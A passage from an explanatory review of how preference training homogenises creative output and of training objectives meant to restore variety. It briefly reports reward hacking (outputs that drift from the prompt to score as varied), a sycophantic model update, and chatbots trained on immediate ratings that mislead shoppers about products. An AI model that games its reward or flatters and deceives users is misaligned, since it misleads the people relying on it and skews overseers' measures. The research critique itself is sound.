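DanceFlux got better at happy faces, so the change is more specific than a general loss of ability. Reward models can have the same bias. Given a description of an angry face and a choice between an angry picture and a happy one, HPSv3 picked the angry one 19% of the time. BLIP, which has had no preference training, was right 96% of the time.

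Guo and colleagues also report that HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. This comparison is weak evidence because the pictures were scored with different prompts. In a fairer test, they compared 2,928 photographs that had deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure with clean generated pictures of the same subjects. Although the prompts asked for the unusual style, HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average.

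Most people probably want attractive pictures and don't want blur, so it makes sense to produce attractive pictures by default. That doesn't justify ignoring someone who explicitly asks for blur, and a model seems able to keep the default while following such requests. Google's Nano Banana handled both conventional and unconventional requests well. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own team's taste partly to avoid an "AI" look, also did better than FLUX.1-dev on the unconventional requests. However, it started from a less processed version of the model, so the choice of raters may not be the reason.

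### Two kinds of reward for music

Raters have even less to agree on when judging music. The prompt "upbeat workout music" could reasonably produce a guitar solo or a techno track. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) used two sources of reward to apply preference training to MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from a written description.

The first combined two automatic scores. One measured how closely the audio matched the description. The other predicted listeners' ratings of sound quality from 1 to 5, and was trained on ratings from people who judged only whether a clip sounded professionally recorded, not the music itself.

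The second source was the choices of MusicLM's users. A public website generated two 20-second clips for each prompt, and users could award a trophy to the one they liked better, with no instructions about what to listen for. Cideron and colleagues kept only choices by people who had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to them.

Experienced listeners then compared the resulting models. Excluding ties, the version trained on the automatic scores beat the original 83% of the time, and the version trained on users' choices beat it 74% of the time. A third version, trained first on the automatic scores and then on users' choices, beat the original 87% of the time, the automatic-score version 66% of the time and the user-choice version 62% of the time.

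Training on both sources at once worked less well. Cideron and colleagues' hypothesis, which fits the results, is that the rewards stop being useful at different times. The model began to over-optimise the user reward in fewer than 2,000 training steps, while the automatic scores needed about 10,000. Stopping joint training early leaves the clips poorly recorded, but continuing lets the model exploit the user reward. So they trained the final version for 10,000 steps on the automatic scores and then for only 1,000 on users' choices, with a KL penalty in the second stage to keep it close to the result of the first.

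The two sources also measured different things. Users chose the clip that better matched their description 51.6% of the time and the one with better predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time, so neither feature mattered much. The user reward model was about as accurate without the description, but its accuracy fell from 60% to 56% when it was given only three to five seconds of a clip, which suggests that users were responding partly to how the music developed.

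Too much training on users' choices made the music match its description far less closely. Beyond a certain point, training on sound quality alone made recordings cleaner but lowered their predicted user preference.

At its best, the user reward model predicted users' choices correctly only 60% of the time. Members of the research team who listened to 156 of the pairs agreed with users just as often. Most of the reasons for users' choices remained unexplained, but training on the user reward still produced clips that other listeners liked. The win rates don't measure whether those clips had started to sound alike.

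### Whose verdict counts

In the reading experiment, experts and general readers compared the same prompted excerpts with the same human-written ones and reached opposite conclusions about quality, so a developer who trains on ratings has to decide whose ratings to use.

The case for popular taste is that most writing is for ordinary readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard their general readers as closer to the book-buying public, and they cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages. If a father likes the bedtime story a model wrote for his daughter, a novelist's low opinion of it gives him no reason to stop reading it. Experts may also agree with one another because they learned the same rules, such as cutting adverbs, during years of writing workshops.

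But there may not be much shared popular taste to follow. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers. The 57% preference for AI prose is therefore an average over people who agreed little more than chance would predict. They may have had different tastes or no strong opinion, and the figures don't show which.

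Experts have also read more, so they are more likely to recognise clichés. A phrase becomes a cliché through repetition, and someone meeting it for the first time has no reason to object. A popular model repeats the same phrases to millions of people, so the phrases that irritate experts today may irritate everyone else after another year of reading them. This is the best argument for giving expert judgement extra weight, but it rests on a prediction that would need testing.

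The experiments described here can't test it, because they record first impressions. Readers saw each short excerpt once, and MusicLM's users chose between 20-second clips. A fair test would give the same people a model's stories for several months, then ask for their opinion again. Their opinion might fall as they learned to recognise the style, or rise, as it often does with songs. GPT-4o's flattering update shows that early approval can be misleading, but people may tire of flattery faster than of a prose style.

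Using experts doesn't guarantee room for unusual work either. Guo and colleagues report that annotators for HPSv3 had to match the judgements of professional artists 80% of the time before taking part. Its developers trained it only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%, a filter that discards the pairs that divide people. The model still prefers a clean picture to a deliberately blurred one when the prompt asks for blur.

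The conflict between the two audiences may also be smaller than it appears. Experts and general readers were 30 percentage points apart on the writing quality of the models' default prose, but 12 points apart on that of the fine-tuned prose, which both groups preferred to the human excerpts. Much of their disagreement was about the default style. At least for short literary passages, a developer could probably please both groups more by changing what the model writes than by choosing which group to listen to.

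## Training objectives that reward variety or originality

A developer can collect the same human choices as before but use them differently in training. Most of the methods below change only one part of preference training, such as which outputs are paired, how much each pair counts, or what the penalty term penalizes.

### Giving unusual winners more weight

DPO gives every preference pair the same weight, so a common kind of good story has more influence than a rare kind because it appears in more pairs. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each pair by how unusual the preferred story is.

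They call the measure deviation. It is the average distance between a response's embedding and the embeddings of all the other responses to the same prompt. The loss for each pair becomes

−δ(winner) · log σ(β log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)))

where δ is the rescaled deviation and the rest is ordinary DPO. The rescaling sets the lowest deviation for a prompt to 0 and the highest to 1. It then multiplies them all by the same factor, so that the weights add up to the number of responses.

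Suppose a prompt has three stories. A and B are 0.2 apart, A and C are 0.6 apart, and B and C are 0.8 apart.

| Story | Average distance from the other two | Rescaled to 0–1 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.7 | 1 | 2.25 |

A pair that C wins counts three times as much as a pair that B wins, so if readers were evenly split between B and C, the weighted data would look as if 75% of them had chosen C. Story A's wins count for nothing, but its losses still count, even if it is the best of the three.

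When a prompt has only two stories, both have the same deviation, so both weights are 1 and the method is identical to DPO. At least half of the prompts in the training data had only two stories, although prompts with more stories supplied most of the pairs.

The same weight also works with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains a base model directly on pairs and needs no reference model. With the weight added, its loss is

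−δ(winner) · [log π(winner) + λ log σ(log odds(winner) − log odds(loser))]

where an output's odds are π/(1 − π). The first term trains the model to imitate the winner, and the second raises the winner's odds above the loser's.

Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on about 421,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts. In each pair of stories, they treated the one with more upvotes as the better one. They then used a separate model, trained to predict upvotes, to score the quality of the generated stories. The best model scored close to GPT-4o on quality, and its stories were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones.

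One prompt described a teleporter that moves the soul and carries a risk of demonic possession. In all four of GPT-4o's stories, the traveller picks up a demon or something like one. In one story from the new model, a husband tries, over badly cooked eggs, to talk his wife into using the teleporter. Another is about a man on holiday in Maui with his grandchildren, and its summary doesn't mention a teleporter.

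Five of the researchers then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's set to contain the best story 68% of the time, against 24% for GPT-4o's, and to be more varied every time. But plain DPO on the Reddit stories had also produced more variety than GPT-4o, so much of the difference in variety probably comes from the training stories. Against plain DPO, the new model won 62% to 26% on variety, and its lead on quality, 50% to 34%, was not statistically significant. The evaluators barely agreed about which of those two sets was more varied. They also read summaries instead of full stories, so the test provides little evidence about the prose.

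Quality fell when the researchers allowed at most four stories per prompt. They suspected that zero weights were the cause, since these affect a larger share of stories when there are few. The version that combines meaning and style makes this worse because it multiplies the square roots of the two deviations, so a story that is the most typical in either meaning or style gets zero weight. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat.

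### Four dimensions of creativity

Variety is only one part of what people mean by creativity. Psychologists usually define a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable, and Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, tried to build all of this into the weight. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by

λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

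where all four scores belong to the winner and the λs set how much each one matters. With λ_d at 1 and the others at 0, this is essentially Chung and colleagues' method. The other three scores work as follows:

- **Novelty** starts from the average distance in meaning between the words of a response. The score is the absolute difference between that figure and the corresponding figure for the preferred responses to the same prompt.
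- **Surprise** is higher when another language model, Gemma 2, gives the response a lower probability.
- **Quality** is the score from an existing reward model.

For training data, the researchers assembled MuCE, a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity. The tests include thinking of unusual uses for an object, inventing metaphors and completing sentences. Between 2 and 75 people rated each response for creativity, and the researchers used a statistical model to drop raters whose scores carried little information. They trained on 42,058 pairs of English responses, with the more creative response in each pair marked as preferred.

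Each version of the model did best on the measure it had trained for. This shows the weighting works, but it is weak evidence of creativity, because the test scored novelty, diversity and surprise by the same definitions used in training. Adding the quality term raised quality and lowered the other scores.

A blind test with human judges is more informative, though it covered only one task, completing sentences, with four prompts. The judges found the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than every baseline, including GPT-4o. The version also trained for quality did slightly worse. But the 320 comparisons were split among five new versions and four baselines, which left about 16 for each pairing, too few to separate close competitors.

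A model trained with DPO on the MuCE pairs, without any of the four terms, scored better overall than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the automatic measures. Much of the gain may therefore come from asking raters which response is more creative instead of which they prefer.

MuCE also includes tests of "malevolent creativity", in which people come up with harmful ideas. Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even when they weren't prompted to.

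### Pairing a rare good answer with a common bad one

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO) leaves the DPO formula alone and changes the pairs. When developers build pairs with a reward model, they usually take the best answer as the winner and the worst as the loser. DivPO instead works in four steps:

1. The model generates a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers whose scores are within ρ percent of the top of the range form the good group, and those within ρ percent of the bottom form the bad group.
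3. The most unusual answer in the good group becomes the winner.
4. The most typical answer in the bad group becomes the loser.

With ρ at 0, this is the usual method of pairing the best answer with the worst, and with ρ at 50, every answer is a candidate. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words are rare in the group, or that another language model judges it unusual.

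In the first experiment, the model invented random people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Llama 3.1 named more than a tenth of them Astrid. Across 10,000 attempts, distinct values made up an average of 8.5% of the answers after one version of DPO and 54.1% after the matching version of DivPO. The paper's abstract describes this as "45.6% more diverse", but 45.6 is the gap in percentage points, and the share of distinct values was more than six times as high after DivPO. More varied answers aren't necessarily more realistic, since many real people share a name or a birthplace.

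In the second experiment, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, and its reward score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the word "witness" appeared in 11 of DPO's 16 lists, while DivPO's most common word appeared in five.

The abstract calls this a 74.6% increase in "story diversity", but the gain for actual stories was much smaller. When the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list, the paragraphs based on DivPO lists had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO lists. They had only 6% more than paragraphs based on the original model's lists, with almost the same reward score. DivPO therefore seems to have restored the variety that DPO had removed and added a little more.

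### Separating two jobs of the KL penalty

In the KL-penalised objective, a single weight, β, controls both how much the outputs vary and how close they stay to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues analysed how this affects outputs when people's preferences differ, then used separate weights for variety and closeness to the reference model.

Suppose a share p of people prefer output A to output B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting that gap into the ideal solution gives

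π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

This is the two-output case of their theorem. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and 80% of people prefer A, the odds among people are 4 to 1. Training at β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so the trained model is about a million times as likely to produce A as B.

Slocum and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the KL penalty, although removing the penalty would make the imbalance worse. Raising the penalty's weight, β, would reduce the imbalance but also keep the model closer to the reference model.

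Their remedy uses an identity:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the generator's entropy, which is high when its outputs are spread out. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the generator produces outputs that the reference model finds improbable. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives each its own weight:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Setting α equal to β gives back the standard objective. For other values, the ideal solution is

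π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

In the table, β stays at 0.1 while α increases. The second column is for the 80% preference, and the third is for two equally good opening lines, one of which the reference model writes 15 times as often as the other.

| α | How often the model gives the majority's choice | Ratio between the two opening lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 99.9999% | 15 to 1 |
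| 0.2 | 99.9% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.3 to 1 |

At α = 1, the reference model's probabilities have almost no effect on which line the model produces. This is useful when both lines are good, but it also makes garbled lines more likely unless the reward rules them out, and there are far more possible garbled lines than sensible ones. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high α and recommend a value between β and 1.

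Raising the temperature also increases variety, but it flattens the probabilities for each token separately, so the chance of an error grows with the length of the answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, only about 37% of 100-token answers will contain no nonsense. SPL instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers and keeps them ranked in the same order.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by training a small Mistral model on general chat preferences. They compared SPL with DPO at higher temperatures, using nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure. SPL offered a better trade-off than ordinary temperature scaling on all nine, but beat every sampling method they tried on only six.

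Their example about a doctor and a relative shows a drawback of the added variety. DPO named the doctor Amelia in both of its stories. With α at twice β, SPL wrote one story about Dr. Alanna and her mother and another about Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister. But the story about Dr. Hughes has three sentences, although the prompt asked for two, and it mentions someone called Brenden without explaining who he is.

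### Maximising entropy above a quality floor

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, reverse the problem. Instead of maximising reward with a penalty, they maximise entropy on condition that the average reward is at least as high as standard training would achieve:

maximise H(π) subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ R

The ideal solution is π*(y | x) ∝ exp(λ · r(x, y)), where λ is set by the quality floor. This formula doesn't include the reference model, so two answers with the same reward are equally likely, even if one was rare before training. This suits jokes and opening lines, but it relies on the reward model to score every kind of nonsense low. A second version, QEMPO-KL, restores the reference model by also limiting the KL divergence from it.

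On a general chat benchmark, four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters scored between 1.2 and 2.5 points higher for variety when trained with the first version (QEMPO) than with the standard objective, on scores of around 40. Quality, as scored by GPT-4o, rose by between 0.02 and 0.24 points out of 10. These gains are small but consistent, though the benchmark isn't specifically about creative writing.

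SPL did less well in the same tests. With Llama 3.1 it produced less variety than the standard objective and scored 6.71 for quality, compared with 7.80. Pan and colleagues attribute this instability to SPL's separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy. But QEMPO-KL's loss for training on recorded pairs also weights them separately, and the two formulas are identical when α = (λ₂ + 1)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the multipliers for QEMPO-KL's two constraints. QEMPO uses the same formula with β at 0. The different results must therefore come from the chosen weights or other details of training, and they don't show that SPL is unsound.

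A separate experiment on mathematics problems exposed a more serious difficulty. When the model generated its own answers during training, its entropy rose too far and the reward collapsed. Wrong answers earned no reward, but the model could still improve its total by making them more random. Pan and colleagues fixed this by rewarding entropy only when the answers were correct, which isn't possible for poems because they have no correct answer.

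### Judging sets and changing other stages of training

The methods above all score or compare single outputs, which was Lee's complaint about image generators. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) comes closer to addressing this by comparing groups of outputs. A group of stories can cover more genres than a single story usually can. In a test on fiction, a small Llama model trained this way scored higher for writing quality than one trained with the usual comparison of single outputs.

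*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a determinantal point process, a tool from probability theory, to reward quality and variety of meaning together. The method treats each output's embedding as an arrow and measures how much space the arrows span. For two outputs with a cosine similarity of s, this measure is 1 − s². It is 0.75 when the similarity is 0.5, 0.19 when it is 0.9, and zero when the embeddings are identical, so a second copy of a good answer adds nothing to the set.

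Supervised fine-tuning can remove much of a model's variety before preference training begins, as it did in the Olmo models, so changing the preference objective may come too late to restore it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts earlier by continuing a base model's pretraining on creative writing chosen for stylistic and narrative variety, and then applies reinforcement learning.

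*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses answers written jointly by a base model and its tuned version instead of preference pairs. The tuned model supplied punctuation and any word where the choice was fairly clear, and the base model took over where many words were possible. The researchers put markers around the base model's passages and fine-tuned the tuned model on 12,000 of these answers. The resulting model inserts the markers itself, so it learns when to write more freely and doesn't need the base model when it is used.

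They also introduced a measure of plot variety. A language model reduces two stories to graphs of characters, places and events, with names replaced by labels such as "Character1", and estimates how many changes would turn one graph into the other. If the larger graph has 20 parts and the conversion takes eight changes, the distance is 8/20, or 0.4. Changing a baker called Elara into a sailor called Tom doesn't affect the distance if the same things happen to both.

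For Llama 3.1, the average plot distance rose from 0.37 to 0.55, and the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories, rose from 2.9 to 4.7. People judged stories from the new models more creative than those from the ordinary tuned models in 70.3% of comparisons.

Sahu and colleagues say that this doesn't sacrifice quality, but some of their own quality scores fell. For all five models tested, GPT-5 mini rated the new versions' stories as less coherent and less relevant to the prompt than those from the ordinary tuned versions. For Llama, relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. A reward model for writing quality scored the new stories higher in four of the five cases. In the fifth, Qwen3 32B, all four quality scores fell and plot distance barely increased.

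### How a model can look varied without being so

Training on a measure can lead to reward hacking, and measures of variety are no exception. The simplest way to write something unlike the other answers is to ignore the prompt. The Maui holiday, the lower relevance scores for CreativeInstruct and similar results for Creative Preference Optimization are some evidence that this happens. When Sahu and colleagues tested a Llama model trained with Ismayilzada and colleagues' method, its stories were more varied than the ordinary model's but scored lower for relevance, at 3.09 compared with 3.99.

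Some measures in Creative Preference Optimization also reward text that few people would call creative. Its novelty score uses an absolute difference, so a response whose words are unusually similar in meaning, such as a list of near-synonyms, can score as highly as one whose words are unusually far apart. The surprise score can reward typing errors because they are also unexpected.

These flaws do less damage when the scores only weight human responses that have already won a comparison. In Chung and colleagues' data, a garbled story would have to receive more upvotes than its rival before its strangeness counted in its favour. The flaws do more damage when a model is rewarded for the variety of its own answers, because it can then learn to produce whatever the measure overrates. This caused entropy to grow uncontrollably in Pan and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

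A model can also score well on a measure and still be repetitive in ways it doesn't cover. Its stories might have very different subjects but all move from grief to quiet hope. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) looked at two such patterns, the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening. Both became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. The preliminary diagnosis is that hidden preferences in the data for certain arcs and openings act as a reward, which training exploits and amplifies.

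This is the strongest evidence against relying on word counts and embeddings. The methods may still be useful, because a model's openings could become less varied while its plots remained more varied than they would be after ordinary DPO. A measure for arcs and openings would help only until someone noticed another pattern it didn't cover.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) treats shifts in theme, swings of emotion and breadth of style as part of the task in creative writing. An entropy bonus does not distinguish these kinds of variety from any others, so it rewards a model equally for varying a character's eye colour and for varying whether she forgives her brother.

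### Varied and good, but original?

Most of these methods assume that a model that writes varied outputs of good quality is thereby more creative. The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Training can make outputs more varied at little cost in quality.
2. A set of outputs that is both varied and good contains original work.
3. So this training makes a model more creative.

The experiments support the first step reasonably well for small models, with some loss of relevance and coherence. The second step is much weaker. Asked for a story about a dog on the moon, a model could write an Aesop-style fable, a hard-boiled detective story and a Victorian ghost story. The stories would be varied and might all be well made, but none would need an idea new to readers.

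A set of works can be varied without any of them being original, because originality depends on how a work compares with everything else that exists. Deviation compares a story only with other answers to the same prompt. If 39 people write their own stories and the fortieth retells an old joke that nobody else thought of, the joke may well get the highest weight. Ismayilzada and colleagues' novelty score has the same limitation because it also compares a story with answers to the same prompt.

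Training objectives that reward variety can still improve a writer's chances of finding an original idea, provided that someone recognises it. An original idea is presumably improbable under any model trained to imitate existing text, so a model that never gives improbable answers is unlikely to produce one.

MuCE uses a more direct measure, people's ratings of creativity itself. But its raters mostly judged short answers to psychological tests, such as listing uses for a brick, and skill at these tests may not transfer to writing a novel. Ismayilzada and colleagues also trained only on samples where the raters fully agreed about creativity, and acknowledge that this may hide real disagreement. Work that divides opinion would be underrepresented.

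### Who says that quality held up

The claim that rewarding variety barely lowers quality depends on the quality scores, which usually came from another model. Chung and colleagues' upvote predictor had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking of stories, and upvotes depend partly on how many people happened to see a post. The reward model used for DivPO didn't penalise lists with the wrong number of words, so the researchers set those scores to zero.

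Automatic judges could misstate how much quality is lost when stories become more varied. They could overstate the loss if training on ordinary preferences leads them to mark stories down for being unusual, or understate it if they miss lapses in logic. The two kinds of judge that Sahu and colleagues used often gave conflicting ratings to the same stories, with GPT-5 mini's coherence ratings falling while the writing-quality model's ratings rose. Both may have been right, since they were scoring different qualities, but a developer could report only the rating that supported a preferred conclusion.

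Human tests are therefore important, but the ones described here were small or brief. Chung and colleagues evaluated their own method from summaries, and Ismayilzada and colleagues' participants compared completed sentences. Neither these tests nor the experiments on style followed people who used a model for months. A reader could easily prefer the ordinary model's polished story in a first comparison but might, by the twentieth, prefer a rougher one with a different ending.

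Users could also tire within a week of a model that wanders from the prompt 10% more often, even if they find it charming at first. Someone using a chatbot to finish a story, for example, wants it to keep to the plot. Karouzos and colleagues found a sharper tension between quality and variety in creative writing than in any of their other tasks. How a writer should balance the two probably depends on whether she is looking for an idea or already has one.

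## Other sources of judgement and direct control by the user

The methods that reward variety still depend on a person, or a model used in their place, comparing finished outputs soon after seeing them. Some researchers have tried using different judges or asking for judgements later. Others propose giving users more control over the output, which might reduce the number of ratings developers need.

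### Learning from writers' edits

An annotator who dislikes both outputs usually still has to pick one, and training then treats the winner as something to move towards. An editor can write something better than either. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on such edits. (Chakrabarty also led the experiment that compared expert and general readers.)

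The data came from an earlier project in which expert writers edited 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, making about eight changes to each. Each pair of original and edited paragraphs includes a preference for the edited version and a quality score from 1 to 10 for both versions.

The researchers tested the reward model on 4,729 judgements of writing from five collections. Its accuracy varied considerably but averaged 74.3%, compared with 64.3% for o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI.

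| What the judges compared | Reward model trained on edits | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI writing (Synthetic Mirror) | 99.8% | 67.7% |
| Drafts and edits from the same project | 72.6% | 41.4% |
| Longer pieces by people and models (Art or Artifice) | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| Two human-written passages (Style Mimic) | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Answers on LMArena, judged by visitors | 51.0% | 59.6% |

The reward model's lead comes entirely from the first two rows. An AI detector scores 100% on the first, so recognising machine text is enough to do well there, and the second resembles the reward model's training data. On the other three rows, o3 averages 71% and the reward model 66%. The reward model also predicts LMArena votes no better than chance, so a developer who trained on experts' edits might not please that site's visitors.

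A second test gives better evidence that the scores are useful. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to find weak phrases in a draft and rewrite them. For each of 100 drafts, they generated 20 edited versions and discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, the highest-scoring edit and a randomly chosen edit, with three writers judging each set. On a scale where 1 is best, the average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the highest-scoring edit instead of a random one.

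Writers were also more likely to prefer the higher-scoring version when the difference in score was larger. They preferred it only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when the scores were more than three points apart.

But the researchers only used the reward model to choose among 20 edits, which moves the output at most about 2 nats from what the editing model would produce without it. They didn't train a generator on the score, so the test can't show how much a generator could be trained on it before over-optimisation sets in. They also didn't measure variety, and editors who all cut the same clichés could easily produce a new uniform style, even if it is better than the old one.

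### Rating an answer after its consequences

Editors can improve a paragraph, but they don't know what will happen when somebody relies on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that an immediate rating is partly a prediction of how useful a response will turn out to be, and that a chatbot can influence this prediction. A shopper who is falsely told that a television has 8K resolution will be pleased at first, then disappointed when it arrives.

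Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating:

1. A language model plays a customer, who asks a chatbot about some products and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A simulation shows how the decision turned out, for example whether the television had the resolution the customer needed.
3. A language model acting as judge sees the outcome and only then chooses between two such interactions.
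4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, by reinforcement learning or DPO.

The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, so the chatbot's exaggeration can change the customer's decision but can't make the purchase turn out well.

To test the result on people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants for a shopping task with hidden product details. Some used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and others used one trained with hindsight. The researchers scored utility as −1 if the shopper bought a product that failed their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one earned the maximum of 1.

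| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, but a developer who surveyed customers right after the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

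The chatbots were small Llama models, and the researchers tried the method only on advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. It's harder to see how the simulation would work for a poem. The simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution without reading the chatbot's sales pitch, but to judge whether guests will enjoy a wedding toast, it has to read the toast and predict their reaction. A toast that exploits the simulator's biases would then get a good simulated outcome, much as it could get a good score from an ordinary reward model.

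Feedback based on real hindsight avoids this problem. A developer could ask the speaker a week after the wedding how the toast went, or ask a novelist whether she kept the suggested chapter. These answers would be slow to collect and many users wouldn't reply, but they would measure how the writing turned out in use, which a quick comparison can't. The shopping experiment is encouraging, but it didn't test this idea.

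### Norms suited to a role

The purpose of the ratings is also open to objection. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role, and that developers should treat people's preferences only as evidence about those standards.

The argument's first premise is that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so the same person may choose differently in another setting or ten years later, and may have no settled preference between two good options. The second is that annotators comparing two answers normally judge whether each is good of its kind, such as whether it follows the instructions, and not which one they would want in their own lives. If both premises are right, the combined choices give a rough picture of a standard rather than the sum of what people want, and that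 standard should be the target of training.

The second premise seems plainly true of paid annotators, who work from guidelines, but it is less true of someone picking a picture for her own use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward can be adequate for a narrow task where people can weigh the relevant values against one another.

In one of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. If the developer only wants to know what users would enjoy, their answer is enough. But a standard for story-writing models might give copyright holders a veto, however many users said yes.

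Roles could also help with problems that ratings tend to hide. A good brainstorming partner offers ideas that differ from one another, so that role would require variety, which no single idea can show. A good editor tells a novelist that her second chapter drags. The same model could follow either standard depending on its role, whereas a single reward for "the better response" has to cover both.

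The main reply is that someone must still choose the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the affected people to negotiate them, and they give several answers to the worry that these people won't agree:

- Developers could use norms that people would agree to if they did negotiate. This saves time, but it gives a lot of power to whoever guesses the result.
- People can agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That is probably right, although "write well" is a rule that everyone accepts and nobody interprets in the same way.
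- Where a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can each use a different one.

The last answer works best for creative tools, because a reader who hates sonnets loses nothing when someone else's model writes them. It works less well when thousands of similar pictures fill the websites that everybody uses.

Under Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a collective version that takes its principles from public deliberation and allows for later changes to them. Such changes matter because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, preference data reflect only what people preferred when the data were collected.

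The wider proposal for negotiated, role-specific norms remains a theoretical argument, and putting it into practice would still require a training signal. A developer who wants a good brainstorming partner has to collect judgements of what counts as one, and a model can over-optimise a score based on those judgements, as it can any other score.

### A separate model of each person's taste

A developer can fit the generator to each user's taste, so people with different tastes don't have to agree. Midjourney does this by building a profile from each user's choices between pairs of images. The user can then apply the profile to later prompts.

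In general, such a system needs a reward that depends on the user as well as the output. A practical version adds a personal correction to a shared reward:

r(x, y, u) = r_shared(x, y) + c(u, y)

where u is the user and c is the correction learned from that user's choices. The shared part covers faults that nearly everyone dislikes, such as a hand with seven fingers. The correction covers matters of taste, and it can be fairly crude because one person supplies so little data. By the rough rule of Aouad and colleagues, 200 choices support about 5.3 nats of optimisation, compared with 12.6 for 300,000.

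Fitting a reward to each user's own choices addresses the averaging problem. In the earlier poetry example, readers who like free verse would get it, whereas the shared reward left them with almost none.

Suppose a model is tuned only on the choices of one user, who picked free verse over rhyme in nine out of ten comparisons. Her odds of choosing free verse are 9 to 1. If the reference model writes both kinds equally often, training at β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, and only one poem in about 3.5 billion rhymes. She would presumably like a rhymed poem now and then, and at β = 1 she would get one in every ten poems. Personal tuning therefore removes the conflict between users but still tends to exaggerate each user's majority choice.

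When a profile narrows what a user sees, her later choices can reinforce the narrowing. If the system shows her only free verse, she can't reveal a new liking for rhyme. Including some outputs made without the profile would help, as would an easy way to turn the profile off. Even as each user's own outputs become more alike, different users' outputs might become less alike because their profiles differ. A study that pooled everyone's outputs could therefore miss the narrowing.

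Midjourney offers the feature, which shows that a company can build it but not how it affects the range of a person's work. The risk is also greater for a chatbot than for a picture generator, because a model with information about a person's likes can learn which flattery works on them.

### Steering by concepts

Lee blames preference training for the sameness of recent generators and proposes avoiding ratings altogether by finding concepts inside a base model and activating them directly. To get a sonnet about quantum computing from a cat's point of view, a user would activate the features for sonnets, quantum computing and cats, and the base model would generate the poem. For more variety, the user would sample from a wider region around those concepts.

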